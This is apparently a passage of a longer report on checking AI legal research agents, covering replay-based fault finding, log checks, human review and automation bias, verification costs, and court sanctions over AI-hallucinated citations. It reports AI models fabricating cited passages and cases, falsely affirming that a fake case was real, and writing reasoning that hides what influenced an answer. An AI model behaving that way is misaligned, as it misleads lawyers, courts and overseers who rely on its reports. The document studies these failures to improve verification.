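Ma and colleagues edited the instruction or plan they suspected of causing a failure, then let the agents continue from that point. This turned 18% of failed attempts into successes on one set of general research tasks and 28% on another. They also found that any of several edits could make the same run succeed. A successful replay therefore shows that the correction was enough to fix the run, but not that the corrected step was the only cause of the failure.

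As in fault injection, the investigator also needs unchanged runs for comparison, because the agent might have succeeded without the correction.

Shen and colleagues used replays to measure the effect of each step in 47 failed coding runs. If an agent succeeds in 12 of 16 replays that start just before a step, but in only 2 of 16 that start just after it, that step reduced its chance of success from 75% to 12.5%. The researchers call the step with the largest drop decisive. Finding it took an average of 331 replays per run, which would be very expensive for long legal research projects.

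They then asked several readers to mark the first mistake in each run, without seeing the replay results. The readers also received ten successful runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and the human annotator worked on 30 of the failed runs.

| Reader | Successful runs with a marked mistake | Failed runs with no marked mistake | Marked steps that were decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 |
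| GPT-6 Astra | 8 of 10 | 1 of 47 | 3 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 47 | 0 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 10 | 11 of 30 | 1 of 19 |
| Human annotator | 1 of 10 | 7 of 30 | 2 of 23 |

None of the readers, including the person, did well at finding the decisive step. The researchers measured the chance of success before and after each of 95 steps that the four OpenAI models had marked, and at 64 of them it didn't fall. Some of the marked mistakes in successful runs may have been real errors that the agent later corrected. Even so, a firm that used GPT-6 Astra to screen its logs could expect many flags on work that turned out well.

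The replay measure can miss faults too, because it compares a step with what the same agent would usually do. If an agent copies the misspelled filter every time, replays from before the search will fail as often as replays from after it, so the success rate will not drop at the search. The method is best at finding mistakes that an agent makes only sometimes. To find a habitual mistake, the investigator has to correct the step, as Ma and colleagues did.

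A practical approach is to have a model flag suspicious steps and then replay the most important ones to test them. This won't solve every case: when Chen and colleagues let their agent rerun parts of a failed run to check its hypotheses, its accuracy rose only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

### A log check that missed the wrong document

Software can check some parts of a log without deciding which step was wrong. Ye and Lin, of the chipmaker Infineon, developed such a check after one model appeared to pass their accuracy test, which required finding 25 technical values in the datasheets of three electronic components. The model gave all 25 values correctly without opening a datasheet, and it made up the passages it cited as sources.

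The cause was a setting that forced the model's output into the format of a finished answer. With one model's hosting software, the setting also prevented the model from writing tool calls. The accuracy test only compared the values with the datasheet, so it could not reveal the problem. A person found it by reading the log.

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules based only on which tools an agent called before giving a correct value. One rule flags a run if the agent never navigated the datasheet. The other flags a run if the agent navigated it but never called the text search or table extraction tools, which it would use to check the datasheet again.

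To test the rules, the researchers withheld the relevant tools in 50 runs and gave the agent the correct value. The rules flagged all 50 runs and none of 207 ordinary successful runs. Detection was guaranteed because the researchers had removed exactly the tools the rules check for. The absence of false alarms is more informative, but the 207 runs cover only 25 distinct values. If each value is counted once, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 11%.

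The researchers also introduced a fault that the rules could not detect. In 100 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, the tools returned either nothing or text from another component's datasheet. The agents usually, and correctly, gave no answer. They answered in eight runs and were wrong each time. In six of these, the agent had accurately read the wrong datasheet. In one, Claude took the operating temperature of a light sensor from a table about a motor driver. The agent had used the expected tools, so neither rule would flag the run.

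Another check searched for each quoted passage in the correct datasheet. It flagged all 11 runs in which an agent had saved a quotation from the wrong datasheet. But in five of those runs the agent had declined to answer, so the check also flagged some agents that had behaved correctly.

None of these checks would catch the Georgia error, because the agent searched, opened *Dunmore* and quoted it exactly. A useful check for legal research would compare the state in the lawyer's request with the court that issued each decision. Software could do this from the log if the log includes the court's name as well as the text of the decision.

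Ye and Lin's checks have seldom been used outside these experiments. Infineon's service had completed 126 extraction jobs, but its logging covered only 17, and no rule had flagged any of those. Seventeen jobs are too few to show how well log checks work in practice.

### What an agent's explanation can reveal

The made-up passages in the datasheet study show why an investigator should treat the log and the agent's explanation as separate evidence. The harness logs each tool call as it happens, but the model writes the explanation, and nothing ensures that the two match. The log can show, for example, that an agent never opened a case it claims to have checked.

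A log of actions does not show why an agent chose one conclusion over another, so an investigator may turn to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested how far such reasoning can be trusted. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%.

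The evaluation group METR got a more encouraging result later that year, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. When a hint was too complicated for a model to follow without working through it in writing, the model's reasoning nearly always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning therefore seems to be better evidence of long calculations than of brief influences, such as someone's opinion. Both experiments used older models, and neither involved legal research.

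Suppose the file for the Georgia case contains a note that the client, the repair shop, hopes not to have to pay. An agent might adopt a weaker argument for the shop because of the note and then give only legal reasons for it. A full log would show that the note was in the text the model read, but not whether it affected the answer. To test that, the firm could remove the note, run the agent several times and see whether the conclusion changes.

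Automated investigators also depend on the agent's written reasoning. When Xu and Gao removed it from runs with inserted errors, the accuracy of three model judges fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. Part of this drop was unavoidable because some of the errors were in the reasoning, as when an agent declared a book ready to be placed before finding it. But the result also suggests that a judge could miss a fault if the agent explained it plausibly.

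The same problem affects the results of Zhou and colleagues. Their judge found errors in what the agents wrote before reaching a correct answer, but some of those errors may not have influenced the answer. Even when the answer is correct, a faulty explanation is a problem if it ends up in the memo, though it matters less if it stays in the agent's working notes.

### When checking the finished document is enough

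A lawyer could reasonably object that how the agent did its research doesn't matter if the memo is sound. Partners do not usually ask junior lawyers for every search they ran. If each cited case is real, current and on point, and the argument follows from the cases, a strange research process does not harm the client.

Qi and colleagues had people check 50 failed runs for errors, and they found 381. Of the errors other than the one that caused each run to fail, the agents later repaired 62%, and another 7% had no effect on anything that followed. Marking an agent down for every error would penalise it even for those it went on to fix. It would also require a reliable way to find errors, which current model judges don't provide.

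Checking the agent's document is enough when a reviewer can verify everything important using only the document and its sources. A quotation is right if it matches the official text, however the agent found it. A reviewer with the whole contract can check a list of its termination clauses without seeing any tool calls. A reviewer who already knows the leading cases can do the same for a memo on a narrow, settled question.

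The approach fails when the memo leaves out an important case. Repeating the research could reveal the gap but would use up much of the time the agent saved. Reading the log is a faster first check, because it lists the courts the agent searched, the terms it used, and the number of results each search returned.

Reading a finished document is also a poor way to predict the quality of the next one. A firm that corrects *Dunmore* in one memo but never looks at the log will leave the misspelled filter in place for every later Georgia question. The firm therefore has good reason to keep a full log of every run, even if nobody reads most of the logs. Reviewers can open the log when a check fails, when the agent reports finding no authority, or when a missed case would do serious harm. If the log shows no working search of Georgia courts, someone needs to run one before relying on the memo. Even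 a working search may have missed a relevant decision.

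## How well people check an agent's work, and how much they must check

A lawyer who reviews an agent's memo is often the last safeguard before it reaches a client or a court. Researchers can measure how many errors lawyers catch, as they do for automated citation checkers, but they have seldom done so. Most experiments count only the errors left in the finished work, which shows how well a person and a tool do together but not how much the person's checking contributed.

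### Law students with and without AI

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis. Law students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested stronger tools with 127 law students, who completed six tasks such as writing to a client and analysing a complaint. According to Michigan Law (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, which draws on a legal database. The figures below come from LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from vLex, which makes Vincent AI.

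| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain (four of the six tasks) | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved (five of the six tasks) | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in all submitted work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing, while the evidence on accuracy was mixed. vLex advertised that its product hallucinated less than humans, but the difference between three hallucinations and four is too small to support that claim. Even the gap between four and 11 could be due to chance. If hallucinations were equally likely in both conditions, a total of 15 would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time.

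The 11 hallucinations are the ones that students failed to remove. Readers can't tell from the published counts how well the students checked, because the model may have produced 11 hallucinations and the students caught none, or it may have produced 110 and they caught 99.

A newer trial suggests that skill at legal writing does not guarantee skill at screening an AI's suggestions. In the trial, described in Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*, about 100 students summarised a legal rule from several sources, applied it to a client's problem and revised the resulting memo. Those who used AI for the summary did 50% to 70% better on it. They also did better at applying the rule, when nobody could use AI, so the early help had not weakened their understanding.

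In the last task, every student revised a memo with AI. Weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse, which means their writers accepted changes they should have rejected. The students had only 20 minutes, according to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, written by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study. The researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are tired or very short of time.

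### Reviewing debt cases in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the checking itself. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. The Los Angeles court handles up to 30,000 default judgment requests in debt cases each year, and its attorneys spend about four minutes on each.

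The researchers built an assistant that recommends whether a case meets each of seven legal requirements. A model first picks relevant quotations and tables from the case file, and ordinary software confirms that they appear there. The model then writes its recommendation from the confirmed passages, which the reviewer can see highlighted in the original document.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly chose which students saw the assistant's recommendations. The last two rows of this table combine the precision and recall figures the researchers report for each requirement.

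| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per requirement | 88% | 94% |
| Average time per requirement | about 49 seconds | about 37 seconds |
| Defects caught | 67 of 89 | 75 of 89 |
| Rejections that were correct | about 34% | about 52% |

The assistant made the students faster and much less likely to reject a sound case. The evidence that it helped them catch more defects is weaker. Six of the eight extra defects they caught involved one requirement, that the plaintiff ask for no more than the original complaint did. They caught one fewer defect in debtors' addresses with the assistant than without it.

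Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes, but students working alone got more of those cases right. Some students therefore accepted a wrong recommendation on a case they would probably have judged correctly alone. The benefit from correct recommendations outweighed this loss. The students' checking also helped, since on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate with the assistant than the assistant was alone.

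The design probably helped, because confirming a highlighted passage is quicker than searching for it. In an experiment with 206 law students, AI highlighting in legal complaints cut the time taken by 30% (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, *Building a Better Lawyer*). Worledge and colleagues note that AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

The task was also unusually well suited to checking. Each case had about 55 pages and a fixed list of requirements, whereas the reviewer of a research memo has no list of the decisions it should cite. But the court's ordinary review lets some serious defects through. In a sample of 92 requests that the court had granted, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to prevent a judgment.

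### Accepting a wrong answer

The evidence on over-reliance (automation bias) is stronger in medicine because researchers there have deliberately given professionals wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

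| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of doctors was wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. A law firm therefore can't assume that a senior partner's review will catch whatever a junior lawyer misses. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good diagnostic tool's would be, so the experiment does not show how doctors respond when errors are rare.

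Training does not remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The second group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower after adjustment.

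That average includes three cases with sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. Because both groups had AI, the trial can't show whether doctors with partly faulty advice did worse than they would have done without it.

Better warnings may help people check a model's work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, calculated from three other models' judgements. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both warnings together, so either could explain the gain.

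In an experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They corrected fewer errors when correcting took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Bad experiences with AI may lead people to check more. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), Indian law students who had met fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. But students who check more may also notice more fabrications.

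The medical results probably overstate the risk that a lawyer will miss a wrong citation, because the lawyer can open the cited case, while a radiologist has no equivalent source to consult. The results are more relevant to questions of judgement, such as whether a precedent covers the client's situation.

### When checking costs more than the tool saves

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that lawyers' duties of honesty and candour require them to verify AI output, which uses up the time AI saves and often leaves little net value. Grange similarly suggests, based on the lawyer's complaint about the 99% accurate system, that a tool has probably slowed the work down if all its output needs review. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) objects that Yuvaraj offers no new empirical evidence.

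Whether an agent saves time depends on how long checking its work takes compared with doing the task by hand. Suppose a task takes a person H minutes, the agent drafts it in M minutes, and the person reviews the draft in R minutes. If a share p of drafts is acceptable and the person redoes the rest from scratch, the average time with the agent is M + R + (1 − p)H. The agent therefore saves time only if p is greater than (M + R)/H.

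*GDPval* (2025), which compares AI with experts on real-world tasks from many occupations, uses a similar calculation. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports GDPval's average times as 404 minutes for an expert to do a task, 109 minutes to review a draft, and about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5 to write one. This table applies the formula to those times.

| Acceptable drafts | Average time with the tool | Speed-up |
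|---|---|---|
| 20% | 437 minutes | 0.93 (slower than working alone) |
| 39% | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 90% | 154 minutes | 2.6 |
| 99% | 118 minutes | 3.4 |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 |

The tool saves time only if more than about 28% of its drafts are acceptable. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time, which gives a speed-up of 1.12 times. Newer models would do better, but even a perfect one could not make this process more than about 3.7 times faster unless reviewing also got faster.

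Given these times, a lawyer with a 99% accurate tool would have to check every draft but would still finish in less than a third of the usual time. The complaint that checking cancels out the time saved is therefore wrong here but correct when checking takes nearly as long as the original work, as it does when the reviewer has to look for missing cases. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) similarly describes the effort of verification as light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work.

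The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft. The assisted students caught 84% of defects. If 1% of memos contained a serious error and reviewers caught 84% of those memos, 16 in every 10,000 memos would still go out with a serious error.

A tool can reduce the amount of checking by indicating which outputs need it. In tests described in *The Checking Problem* (2026), people had to review all the output of a tool that gave no confidence signal. When the tool had to cite sources and give confidence scores, they had to review only 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Adding a self-check reduced the share only to 44%, made the tool 2.3 times slower and pushed errors over the limit. A firm that skipped half its reviews on this basis would still need to confirm that the confidence scores were reliable on its own files.

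For internal work that no rule requires a lawyer to check, a firm that knows the tool's error rate can compare the cost of review with the cost of the errors it would catch. Suppose a review costs $300 and catches 80% of serious errors, and each error that gets through costs $30,000. Reviewing pays if more than 1.25% of outputs contain a serious error ($300 / (0.8 × $30,000)), so the firm could reasonably skip the review if the tool is 99% accurate. If an error would cost $300,000, the threshold falls to 0.125% and the same tool's outputs need a full review.

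### Sampling the discarded documents

Lawyers already estimate error rates in electronic document review, or e-discovery. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search hundreds of thousands of files and hand over the relevant ones. Williams notes that for more than a decade courts have accepted software that sorts these files, because lawyers can measure how well it worked on the particular collection.

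Suppose the software selects 100,000 of 600,000 documents as relevant and discards the other 500,000. Reviewers read a random sample of 1,500 selected documents and find that 1,200 are relevant. The estimated precision is therefore 80%, which means about 80,000 of the selected documents are relevant.

To estimate recall, the reviewers also need to know how many relevant documents the software missed, so they read a random sample of 1,500 discards and find none that are relevant. If a share x of all the discards were relevant, the chance of this result would be (1 − x)¹⁵⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when x is about 0.2%. The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.2%, so the 500,000 discards could still contain up to about 1,000 relevant documents.

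What this means for recall depends on how many relevant documents the software found.

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents possibly missed | Lowest recall consistent with the clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 1,000 | 98.8% |
| 8,000 | 1,000 | 88.9% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 44.4% |

A sample with no relevant documents is therefore reassuring when such documents are common, but it is weak evidence when they are rare. If the reviewers had found three relevant documents among the 1,500 sampled discards, the best estimate would be 1,000 missed documents, with an upper bound of about 2,600.

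The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every relevant document they read. If they recognised only 75%, roughly the share of defects that unaided students caught in the Los Angeles study, the bound would rise from 1,000 to about 1,300. The sample also does not show how important the missed documents are, and a single missed email could decide the case.

### What 300 clean runs establish

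The same limit applies to agents. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because an agent that failed 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a record. A firm that used it for 2,000 memos a year could still expect up to 20 failures. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of runs without a failure, so showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs, all without a failure. Checking them at an hour each would take a lawyer well over a year of full-time work.

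Asking 60 questions five times each gives a firm 300 runs, but less evidence than 300 different questions would. If the agent tends to succeed or fail consistently on a given question, like agent A in the earlier example, the firm has learned about little more than 60 questions. The upper bound on the agent's failure rate for new questions would then be closer to 5%.

As with other repeated-run tests, the result applies only to similar questions and an unchanged system. A run also counts as clean only if the reviewer could have recognised a failure. A reviewer who checks only the citations in 300 memos and finds no errors can't put an upper limit on how often the agent misses an important case.

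### Following a procedure and knowing that it works

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, argues that following a review procedure cannot justify relying on a tool unless there is evidence of how often, how badly and how noticeably the tool fails at the task. Williams finds that courts and bar associations lack this evidence and instead prescribe policies, training, pilot projects and human review.

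A signature on a filing does not show that the review was effective. In a Mississippi case Williams describes, a law firm's written policy required independent verification, yet one of its lawyers filed hallucinated material. Review statistics can also mislead. If lawyers accept most drafts at first reading, the tool may be reliable or the lawyers may be lenient.

Williams thinks small private tests do not fill the gap, because firms seldom record or share them and the results go out of date. The results may also not apply to other tasks. A lawyer who has successfully used a tool to summarise short documents has little evidence of how well it drafts arguments from long ones.

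Williams treats e-discovery as the exception because the documents form a fixed set, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. A generated memo is a single piece of writing, and checking it fully can take as much work as writing it. A firm can still sample an agent's memos on one type of question and estimate how often they fail, though that rate cannot establish that a particular memo is sound. Williams therefore goes too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply to such documents. Williams' own research agenda includes a call for failure rates by task.

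The Los Angeles trial also shows that researchers can measure how often reviewers catch errors, at least for a well-defined task. Doing so took 66 students, a four-hour session and a carefully labelled set of cases, which is more than most law firms could manage for each of their tools.

A lawyer could argue that professional duty requires checking an AI tool's output however low its error rate, because even a rare invented case can mislead a judge. *Responsible Legal Augmentation* attributes this position to a 2025 judgment of the English High Court, which allowed lawyers to use AI only if they independently verify its output.

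The reply is convincing for citations. Looking up a case is quick, so whoever signs a brief can check every one, even if the tool invents only one in 10,000. The reply is much less helpful for relevant authorities the tool missed. Williams lists the alternatives to repeating all the research: declining the task, working without the tool, using it only for parts the lawyer can check, or checking what is feasible and accepting the remaining risk. Duty makes the lawyer responsible for mistakes but doesn't identify where to look for them, so choosing sensibly among these options requires evidence of how often the tool misses cases on similar questions.

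### A proposal for supervised legal discovery

When review time is limited, people can check only the outputs that the agent is unsure about. *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for privilege review, in which lawyers look for confidential legal communications that they may withhold from the other side. Releasing one by mistake can forfeit its protection.

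Researchers at Google tested the idea on 5,000 synthetic documents that two attorneys had labelled. An agent running on GPT-4o classified each document ten times. If its answers varied by more than a set threshold, the system sent the document to an attorney, so a lower threshold meant more documents for attorneys to review.

| Method | Documents sent to an attorney | Reported rate of privileged documents wrongly released |
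|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0% | 8.3% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 23.7% | 3.2% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 47.9% | 1.7% |
| Attorney reviews everything | 100% | 0.4% |

In this simulation, sending uncertain documents to attorneys reduced the rate of wrongful releases, by 61% at the 0.5 threshold. Sinha and colleagues also claim that this setting would save 76% of attorney hours at a risk "comparable" to full manual review. But the system would release 3.2% of privileged documents, eight times the attorneys' rate of 0.4%. Among 10,000 privileged documents, that is about 320 releases instead of 40. The estimated saving also assumes that the documents sent to attorneys take no longer than average to review, although they are probably the hardest ones.

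The reported rates do not match the study's recall figures. The agent alone had a recall of 0.74, so it should have missed 26% of privileged documents, not 8.3%. Treating the rates as shares of all documents cannot explain the whole table, because about a third of the documents would have to be privileged to match the agent's figures, but only a tenth to match those for manual review. The downward trend is more believable than any single rate.

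Much of the proposal is argued rather than shown by tests. It includes four layers of protection: a check that the agent's plan is feasible, checkpoints on its reasoning, a trial run before it changes any records, and the referral of uncertain documents. The researchers did not test the layers separately, so the results do not show how much each one contributes. They argue that a log of every step would satisfy court rules on auditing. The threshold they recommend starting with, 0.4, is not among the three they tested. They leave tests on real document collections to future work, along with a full study of how much attorney time the system saves.

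The method also misses errors that the agent makes consistently, because it relies on disagreement among the agent's own answers. If the agent misclassifies a document the same way all ten times, the agent appears certain and no attorney sees the document. A firm using such a system would therefore need attorneys to sample the documents it released without review, as they sample discards.

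## Court rulings and other reports of failures in practice

Court rulings describe errors that nobody removed before they reached a judge. The best-known early example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers suing an airline filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two lawyers and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" Hicks notes that appeals courts now quote that line to other lawyers.

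### More than 2,000 decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. By November 2026 it held more than 2,000 from courts around the world, according to Hicks. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, has cited the database.

A bad filing enters the database only if a court found or implied, in a written decision, that a party relied on material invented by AI. Charlotin, or one of the lawyers and other readers who send in cases, must also come across the decision.

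Eugene Volokh, a law professor, has also looked for such rulings. In March 2025, a Westlaw search found 11 opinions from the previous 30 days, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025). On a single Friday a year later, six courts issued opinions noting false citations or quotations, according to the same blog's *Just on One Day—Last Friday—Six Courts Issued Opinions Noting Fake Cites* (2026). Four of the six concerned filings by lawyers. That Friday was probably busier than average, since it prompted a blog post, but courts are clearly reporting the problem far more often than they were a year earlier.

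The database has no figures for how many filings self-represented people and lawyers each prepare with AI. Without them, the large share of self-represented people doesn't show that they make mistakes more often than lawyers when they use AI.

### The State Farm case

On August 7, 2026, lawyers for Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga told the court in a Los Angeles lawsuit that they could not find some of the cases cited in State Farm's pretrial filings. Meni-Siliga alleges that delays involving State Farm, her insurer, kept her from repairing her home after a 2020 fire. She eventually lost the house to foreclosure. State Farm disputes liability.

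Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, then reviewed the filings. She reported seven citations to non-existent cases across eight filings, according to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*. She also found wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. Capriel's *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* (2026) and LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (2026) soon covered her firm's admission. The firm apologised and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*.

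Robinson had used Irys, a platform for legal work. According to Brinsa, a commentator on AI failures, Robinson said she had mistakenly believed that Irys was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. According to the platform's current documentation, Irys searches case law through CourtListener, offers citation checking as a separate feature called Cite Check, and needs no Westlaw subscription. Brinsa rightly cautions that that documentation does not establish which version or features Robinson had.

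A Los Angeles judge ordered a State Farm attorney who had filed several of the motions to pay $999.99, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. A sanction of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, which disciplines lawyers, and the judge presumably chose the lower figure to avoid that.

### A test that would have exposed the misunderstanding

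A firm could have tested both of Robinson's beliefs in an afternoon. A lawyer could have tested whether Irys checked citations on its own by adding five invented cases to a draft, putting the draft through the usual steps and looking for warnings.

Five invented cases would be enough to show whether any check runs, which is all the firm needs to know. Measuring how well the check works would take many more. Even a checker that caught only half of all invented cases would miss all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), so a draft returned with no warnings would be strong evidence that no check had run.

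The tester has to follow the same steps as the firm's lawyers. Someone who ran the draft through Cite Check might see all five fakes flagged and conclude that the platform catches invented cases, but those flags would not protect a colleague who files drafts without opening Cite Check.

The firm could have tested the Westlaw connection by asking Irys to open a decision that is on Westlaw but not on CourtListener, then comparing the text with the original. A log of Irys's tool calls would be a more direct check, because it would list the databases Irys had searched.

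A benchmark score would probably not have helped. A platform can answer most legal questions correctly with CourtListener alone, and a buyer cannot learn from its score which checks run by default. The draft showed no sign of the problem either, because an unchecked draft looks the same as a checked one, just as a search that silently ignored a filter looks like one that worked.

### Real cases, false descriptions

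Other rulings involve errors that a simple lookup would miss. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the defendants complained in January 2026 that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction and acknowledged using an AI tool to revise the brief without verifying the citations. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026).

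Correcting the brief by removing the quotation marks made it harder to check. Software can search an opinion for quoted words, but someone has to read the opinion to judge whether a description of it is fair.

In *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal from March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court listed 22 problematic authorities cited in a brief, according to Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*. Some cases did not exist. Others were real, but the brief misdescribed their holdings or attributed invented quotations to them. It also misquoted statutes and court rules. One citation, to *Kennedy v. Kennedy*, combined the name of a real unpublished opinion with a made-up reporter number and holding, so a search for the name alone would have found a real case.

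The court struck the brief and dismissed the appeal, so the client lost his chance to challenge the divorce decree.

AI can also invent facts. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a defence lawyer whose brief contained police testimony made up by ChatGPT. The lawyer told Reuters that he had used ChatGPT to summarise the trial. Catching the error required comparing the summary with the trial record, because checking case citations would not have revealed it.

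### A protocol that relied on a paralegal

Some offices have rules for using AI and still file false material, like the Mississippi firm whose written policy required independent verification. In *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California appeal from July 2026, Del Biaggio's lawyer told the court that his office had "protocols requiring human verification of all outputs using primary sources", but the opening brief contained fictitious quotations on important points.

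According to the parts of the opinion that Reason published, the lawyer had used AI to add the quotations during breaks in another trial, and then asked his paralegal to verify them. She had checked every source in an earlier draft, but after a brief exchange with him, she believed that he had already verified his additions, so neither of them checked the quotations.

The court found the protocol inadequate even without the misunderstanding, because the lawyer had never planned to read the cases himself or have another lawyer read them. It also considered the invented quotations a warning sign. They stated exactly the rule he wanted, and one was attributed to the California Supreme Court, yet he had found nothing like them when he researched the same issue for the trial court.

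He learned of the problem from his opponents' motion for sanctions but took more than three months to withdraw the false statements. The court ordered him to pay $1,500.

A bigger firm does not necessarily have better checks. In October 2025 a San Diego judge found that a firm of more than 250 lawyers had cited authority that was "miscited, non-existent or inapposite", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Concludes Filings (from >250-Lawyer Firm) Contained AI Hallucinations* (2025).

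### False references in a government report

Consultants have made similar mistakes. In 2025 the Australian government published a report by Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist, including a book attributed to one of his colleagues. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

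The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Deloitte had produced a corrected version of its report, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and had agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but readers could not have confirmed this from the false references.

Unlike a legal brief, a consultant's report usually has no opponent with a reason to attack it and no judge who has to rule on it. The problems in this report came to light because a reader happened to know the field.

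### Who has to verify, and what counts

In *Del Biaggio*, the court quoted the California State Bar's guidance, which requires a lawyer to review all AI output, including the analysis as well as the citations, for accuracy before submitting it. A paralegal or software can help, but a lawyer must still do the review.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court held that attorneys must read the authorities they cite and check that those authorities support the filing's claims. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the court fined the lawyer $10,000 for briefs "replete" with fabricated quotations and citations. Under the court's standard, a lawyer could not rely on Cite Check alone, even if it worked perfectly, because confirming that a case exists does not show that it supports a claim.

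Bloomberg Law's *LA Lawyer Sanctioned After Opposing Counsel Claims AI Misuse* (2025) reports that another California appeals court fined a lawyer $7,500 over fabricated quotations and misstated cases. The court did not need to decide whether AI had produced the errors, because the justices reasoned that whoever signs a brief is responsible for its content.

Courts can hold supervisors responsible too. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), a lawyer submitted a brief with fake citations to a federal court in California under their supervisor's name. The supervisor also failed to respond to one of the court's orders. The judge fined him $1,001, mainly for poor supervision, and told him to send the ruling to every attorney and paralegal at the firm, as Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) reports.

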